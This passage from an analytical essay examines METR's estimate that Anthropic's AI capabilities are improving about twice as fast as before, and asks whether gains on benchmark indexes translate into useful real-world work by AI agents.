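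They also ran the method on real models. It found the acceleration of spring 2024 and estimated it at a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of two they had required for a detection. The best-established acceleration in the data would therefore not have counted as a detection. A lower threshold would have caught it but would also have produced more false alarms.

Any estimate of a recent slope has to rely on a few models released close together. If the errors in their scores are independent, the standard error of the slope is:

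standard error of slope = typical error of one score / √(sum of (date − average date)²)

The table assumes that a typical score is off by 1.5 points and that a new model comes out every six weeks.

| Period covered | Models | 95% margin on the slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | ±17 |
| 6 months | 5 | ±7 |
| 1 year | 9 | ±3 |
| 2 years | 17 | ±1 |

If progress doubled from its recent pace of 14 points a year, the increase would be indistinguishable from noise after three months but fairly clear after six. Forcing the new trend line to start where the old one ends would cut the table's first margin to about ±11, but a one-off jump would then look like a steeper slope. The table's margins are also too small, because recent models share benchmarks, and an error in the estimated difficulty of a shared benchmark doesn't average out.

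### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after its staff had worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and looked at benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

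The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds the company's own benchmarks and unreleased models. Benjamin Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while the public index relies more on mathematics at its top end.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models in the assessment. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff saw the models' scores but did not try the models and had not asked to.

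METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and put the recent slope at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

METR's overall judgement, which also draws on interviews and internal data, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Most of its team, but not all, shared this overall judgement. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power.

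### How the choices move the figure

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that when METR also varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

This assumption determines the shape of the S-curve. If a model solves every task below its capability level and fails the rest, its score is the share of tasks below that level. The curve flattens more slowly near the top if the benchmark includes a few extremely hard tasks.

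On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the ECI's usual curve can be compared with one based on a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of difficulty that is equally steep in the middle. A rise from 50% to 73% is worth about ten points on either curve. A rise from 95% to 97.5% is worth 7.2 points on the usual curve and 5.0 on the other. Switching to the normal curve therefore hardly changes the measured progress of older models in the middle of the range, but cuts that of newer models near the top by almost a third. If all of Anthropic's recent gains had come from such high scores, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to 1.3. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

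The result also depends on which dates are compared. METR compares the recent pace with that from March 2024 to October 2025, and it lists an unusually slow early period at Anthropic as one reason its estimate could be too high. The next table uses the public index to show how much the choice of dates can change the result. It divides Anthropic's pace after Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, by its pace before, using only the ECI scores of the first and last model in each period.

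| Start of the earlier period | Ending with Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Ending with Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Ending with Claude Fable 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

These ratios are rough because the scores come from three editions of the index and each pace is based on two models. But all six are above one, so the public index also shows that Anthropic sped up, though the size of the speedup depends on which models are compared.

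Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, both report that the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and favour the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If such tuning inflated the rivals' earlier scores, including them would make the old pace look too fast and hide part of the acceleration, which would favour the higher figure. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

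### What the unreleased models add

The largest jump in Anthropic's scores came with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a class larger than Opus. From public models alone, one could argue that this was a one-time jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that this reading was valid until METR published scores for newer internal models, which kept rising after the jump.

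A mixture of the two is possible. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the chart well. In that case, part of the 1.9 would come from Anthropic's decision to train a larger model. Anthropic could do that again, but each further increase in size needs much more computing power.

The unreleased models are only slightly ahead of the released ones. Two of them have the same dates on METR's chart as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Model 2 was 1.5 AECI points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's August risk report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi suspects that the index underrates Model 2, because Anthropic built it for internal use and may not have given it a full range of general skills.

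A secret lead of 1.7 points can't explain why Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year faster than the public one. Even if the whole lead had developed within the year, it would have added only 1.7 points to the yearly gain.

METR dated each of these models by when it became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which puts a model that was never released on the same timeline as the others. This works if every model gets the same kind of date. Suppose a company's models gain 29 points in a year, but an analyst uses the public release date for the first model and an internal date two months before release for the last. The gain then appears to take ten months, which raises the apparent pace from 29 to 35 points a year.

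### Compute, staff or AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and a rough calculation supports this. Steady growth in compute adds the same number of points each year, so compute could have caused the acceleration only by growing faster. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds about nine ECI points. If AECI points are of similar size, compute alone could raise progress from 15 to 29 points a year only if yearly compute growth rose from about 4.5-fold to roughly 150-fold. The estimate comes from older Llama models, but it would have to be far off for compute to explain the acceleration.

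METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The evidence for this share, some of which comes from staff, is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these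 polls as very loose evidence. If they were anywhere near accurate, most of the productivity gain must be lost before it reaches the finished model.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents raise researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If that code is as good and as concise as before, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Doubling researchers' output would also not necessarily double the progress of AI models, because experiments still have to wait for chips and many fail.

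METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It adds that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR had submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, forecasts, and measures that link the use of AI to better models. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

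Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend, as dprkay did, but not most of the case for what caused it. They can't recompute the 80% either, though METR presents that figure as a guess. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities work. Bot Mutiny reports that a member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

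Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for withholding summary figures, such as how much each cause contributed. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks and say where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

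### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress as a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. It had already published slope ratios in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to thezvi, the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models, reported an acceleration of about 1.7, and the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September reported at least 1.5. METR's 1.9 comes from a similar comparison that adds newer internal models.

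In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

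In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, also of METR, thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has probably been crossed by now. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

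The estimate is so close to two that the answer depends on how the test is worded. The 1.9 is the total change in pace, whatever its cause. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7, or by 1.6 if one divides the new pace by what it would have been without AI. Both figures are below two, though the interval for the total extends well above two. No index could show whether the true value is 1.9 or 2.1.

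### One company or the whole frontier

By September 2026 the public record was still rising at 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear break after 2024. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's result, because Anthropic's models weren't setting the records for much of the period. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points below Epoch AI's trend line, and a company gaining 11 points a year on that line needs about five months to close that gap. So until spring 2026 the public frontier would have looked the same whether or not Anthropic had sped up, which left less than half a year of useful data before Epoch AI's September analysis.

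Todd describes a similar effect in AI companies' revenue, where the combined growth rate can rise even if neither company's does. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. On this account, the 2024 break was in OpenAI's trend, and Anthropic's models showed no similar break until late 2025, when theirs was about the same size. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. Nobody credits AI agents with the first break, because they weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist suggests that the second may have the same cause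 as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would have reached Anthropic later.

OpenAI's scores fit this account. From o1-mini to GPT-5, its best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by 15 or 16 points a year, or about 18 using Astra's revised score from November. OpenAI's researchers also have capable agents helping them, so if that help doubles the pace of progress, we would expect a clearer change in its scores.

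The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before the break. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore works only if there was a delay between the technique's first use and its use at full scale. METR, which saw the data on reinforcement learning, still attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. But it also thinks other causes mattered a great deal at the start, so each account may be right about different months. The public evidence for a late arrival of reinforcement learning in 2025 seems to me about as good as that for AI help in 2026, but neither is strong.

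### Observations that would separate the explanations

The simplest check would be for Anthropic to publish the AECI scores of its public models next to their ECI scores. If the same models accelerated much more on AECI than on ECI, the choice of benchmarks would explain part of the 1.9. New tests from outsiders would also help, because Anthropic's developers couldn't have optimized for them and no model would be near the maximum score yet. METR concedes that AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Naam argues that benchmark trends in general far outpace what AI does in real work.

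Other developers' models would provide the best evidence on the role of AI help. Several companies have access to agents of similar quality, so the agents' effect should not be confined to one company.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI help with research | Anthropic's pace keeps rising as its models improve, and other developers speed up too |
| Reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late | Anthropic settles at a new steady pace, and OpenAI shows no second break |
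| A one-off gain from larger models | The pace falls back towards the old one until the next increase in size |
| Different benchmarks | The same models accelerate less on the public index and on new tests |
| Saturated benchmarks | The estimate changes once harder tasks enter AECI |
| Too little data | The ratio drifts towards one as more models come out |

Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's assessment, is the first new data point. It scored 174, about six points above the public trend line. We would expect this if a faster-improving company had taken the lead, but a one-time jump would produce the same result.

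Anthropic has gained about 25 points a year on the public index since Claude Opus 4.5. If it stays in front and keeps that pace, the record should reach about 186 by May 2027 and 199 by November 2027. At 14 points a year from the same starting point, the record would reach 181 in May and 188 in November. The gap in May would be about as wide as the uncertainty interval of one strong model, so the public index probably can't distinguish the two paths before the second half of 2027.

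## Does a rising index mean more useful work?

For most people, a faster-rising index matters only if it means AI can do more of their work. The ECI could gain a steady 14 points a year while AI's success at ordinary work rises faster, more slowly, or only in some jobs.

Usefulness may not rise in proportion to success either. Suppose someone gives an AI agent a three-hour task and spends half an hour explaining it and checking the result. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, delegating saves 11 minutes on average. If the success rate doubles to 46%, delegating saves 53 minutes, almost five times as much. But if explaining and checking took 90 minutes, delegating would waste time at either success rate.

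### Why benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work

Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. One of METR's eight-hour tasks, described in a review on the blog emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program with a graphics chip. A computer can time the new program and check its output. But as Lee points out, workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

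Self-contained tasks are also the easiest for developers to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to recognise success. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) points out that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training. It would therefore be hard for METR to build a gradable benchmark that doesn't overstate real-world performance, because the tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones developers use in training.

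Passing an automatic test doesn't guarantee usable work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short web summary, reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and broken conventions. If maintainers always rejected half, a rise from 40% to 80% on the benchmark would still double the number of usable changes. The trend would be a misleading measure of growth in usable work only if the rejected share changed, for instance because training improved models' test results more than their code quality.

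### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's November edition of *Research acceleration* gives success rates for tasks that the company's own researchers assign to coding agents. In October 2026, agents working on their own completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

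| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives agents' success rates in broader task categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

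Agents did worst at writing code for serving models and better at answering colleagues' questions, even though code is easier to check automatically. Ease of checking therefore doesn't explain the order by itself. Task length may explain part of it, since answering a question usually takes less time than changing a large system.

For the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated success by having another AI agent classify researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier judged whether the task had succeeded wherever it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome and omitted from its chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for the November edition, as Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so the figures from the two editions may not form one series.

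An AI judge's mistakes matter most when success is rare. If it misjudged a tenth of successes and a tenth of failures, a true success rate of 4% would appear as 13%, and a true rate of 31% as 35%. OpenAI's figures would then understate how much agents improved on the longer tasks.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing serving code, the rates in the table would average 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the average would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. In September, however, OpenAI said researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would instead lower the success rate if these are harder than other tasks of the same estimated length.

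### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that charts based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in real work, and that the gap is widening. He compares 80% time horizons as follows:

1. He estimates horizons for models that METR hasn't measured, using the rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon.
2. From the companies' own data, he works out how long a task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. For Google, which published a chart similar to OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model, the answer is about nine minutes.
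3. He adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards, because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible requests and from faulty tools. The adjusted figure is about 16 minutes.
4. He divides the benchmark-based estimates by these figures. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

The two ratios imply benchmark-based horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as those Naam finds in real work.

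A constant gap, even a 33-fold one, would mean that real work lags behind the benchmarks but improves at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore the more important one. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

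OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's S-curve to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
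| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At these rates, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, only a little more slowly than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double. The 80% values are much less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, but they are consistent with the slow growth Naam describes. So the gap with METR's tasks is widening quickly at 80% success and only slowly at 50%.

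Part of this difference also appears on METR's own tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. So a model can get much better at long tasks while failing short ones about as often as before.

Failures that have nothing to do with an agent's ability also affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. With a curve like October's, if one request in ten were impossible, the measured 50% horizon would be about 30% too short and the 80% horizon about 65% too short. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says the remaining uncertainty hardly affects his conclusions.

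At 50% success, the gap is smaller but still large. Faisal gives a second-hand figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

### Whose hours, and how much help

Much of the gap may come from how human time is measured. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same task counts as shorter in OpenAI's data. Naam accepts that this difference could be as much as tenfold. Dividing his ratios by ten leaves a gap of three- to fourfold, or seven to eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. But ten is the upper end of the range, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

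Human help can make real-world results look better than METR's, because METR's agents work alone. In OpenAI's September data, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A comparison with METR should exclude those successes, and OpenAI's November rates, which cover tasks that agents completed on their own, appear to do so. But assisted successes should count when judging usefulness, since an agent that needs one correction may still save hours.

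METR had already conceded much of Naam's point about the level. It says on its time-horizons page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work, and it reports that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. The *AI 2027* forecasters also said that benchmark times and real-world times might differ a lot, as Naam acknowledges. These concessions don't address his claim that the gap is widening.

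thezvi draws almost the opposite conclusion from METR's assessment of Anthropic, arguing that AI development is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The two views conflict less than they seem to. METR's assessment mainly concerns how fast new models improve on an index, while Naam looks at which tasks a company's staff can safely hand over. Both could be right if better benchmark results take a long time to become reliable work.

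### Tasks without an answer key

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues test this more directly by adding open-ended tasks that matter for automating AI research but that a computer can't easily mark. Models did badly on two of these tasks, designing new evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

On tasks with checkable answers, by contrast, the trend continued. Faisal reports that the length of tasks that frontier models can complete is still doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

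These results show a large difference between kinds of work at one point in time, but they don't yet show whether that difference is growing. Since no model produced a useful evaluation, that task has the same problem as any benchmark with scores at the floor. The philosophy task looks more promising for tracking progress, since METR can measure how far models fall short of people and repeat the test on later models.

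### Measuring the work itself

Some tests measure how much AI agents' work is worth. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such measure, METR's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better deal below that budget, and the person is the better deal above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It based this estimate on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, and calls it very uncertain.

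Six AI models then tried to improve a highly optimised version of the program, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would improve it by about 4%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

The newer models clearly did better, but even they contributed little on a task where success is measured by time. So a task can be hard for AI even when its results are easy to check. People had already made 82 rounds of improvements, so finding another one takes a good idea, and the contributors had spent most of their own time on ideas that failed.

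Performance on office work looks even worse when only perfect results count. Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

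A model can score this low and still do quite good work. If a task had 20 independent requirements, a model with an 85% chance of meeting each one would meet all of them 4% of the time, and a model with a 95% chance would do so 36% of the time. On an all-or-nothing measure, steady improvement can therefore look like no progress for years and then a sudden leap. Whether the leap would matter depends on how much work it takes to find and fix the last mistakes. According to The Decoder, stronger models tend to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that depend on combining several sources, so their mistakes are harder to spot.

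Agents are also unreliable on everyday tasks. ShellBench tests them on personal errands in a simulated environment of emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each task three times. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Astra ranked above Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and below it in another.

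### Two trends to set beside the index

AA-Briefcase and ShellBench are too new to show a trend, but OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, such as planning meals and finding a kindergarten, has scores for two models. About 100 ChatGPT users helped write the tasks and marking criteria. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, scored 80%.

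The ECI formula lets us compare this rise, and the one on OpenAI's research tasks, with the index. A benchmark's slope sets how much each ECI point multiplies the odds of success, so we can estimate the slope each kind of work would have if it were a benchmark in the ECI. For the research tasks, the table assumes that the models OpenAI's researchers used improved by 14 ECI points a year.

| Test | Increase in ECI | Increase in odds of success | Implied slope |
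|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks, 2–4 hours | About 8 points | 2.9-fold | 0.13 |
| Research tasks, 4–8 hours | About 8 points | 3.6-fold | 0.16 |
| Everyday tasks | 14 to 17 points | 4.1-fold | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| WeirdML | – | – | 0.08 |
| ARC-AGI | – | – | 0.21 |

So success on these tasks rose about as much per ECI point as scores on ordinary benchmarks do. This is the best evidence that gains on the index carry over to real work, but it is limited. All the figures come from OpenAI, each slope is based on two dates, and the mix of research tasks may have changed. OpenAI's models may also have improved faster or slower than the trend over those seven months.

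Better agents may speed up parts of a project more than the whole. By October, the typical OpenAI researcher was using 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Yet according to the iXBT article, OpenAI's models have improved by only 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI.

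Some of the new agent work may not have reached finished models yet. The effect on the final result may also be weaker because, according to OpenAI's September post, the work agents can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time and becomes the bottleneck. If agents did half of a project's work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the project would go twice as fast. Better agents could speed it up further only by taking over some of the people's half.
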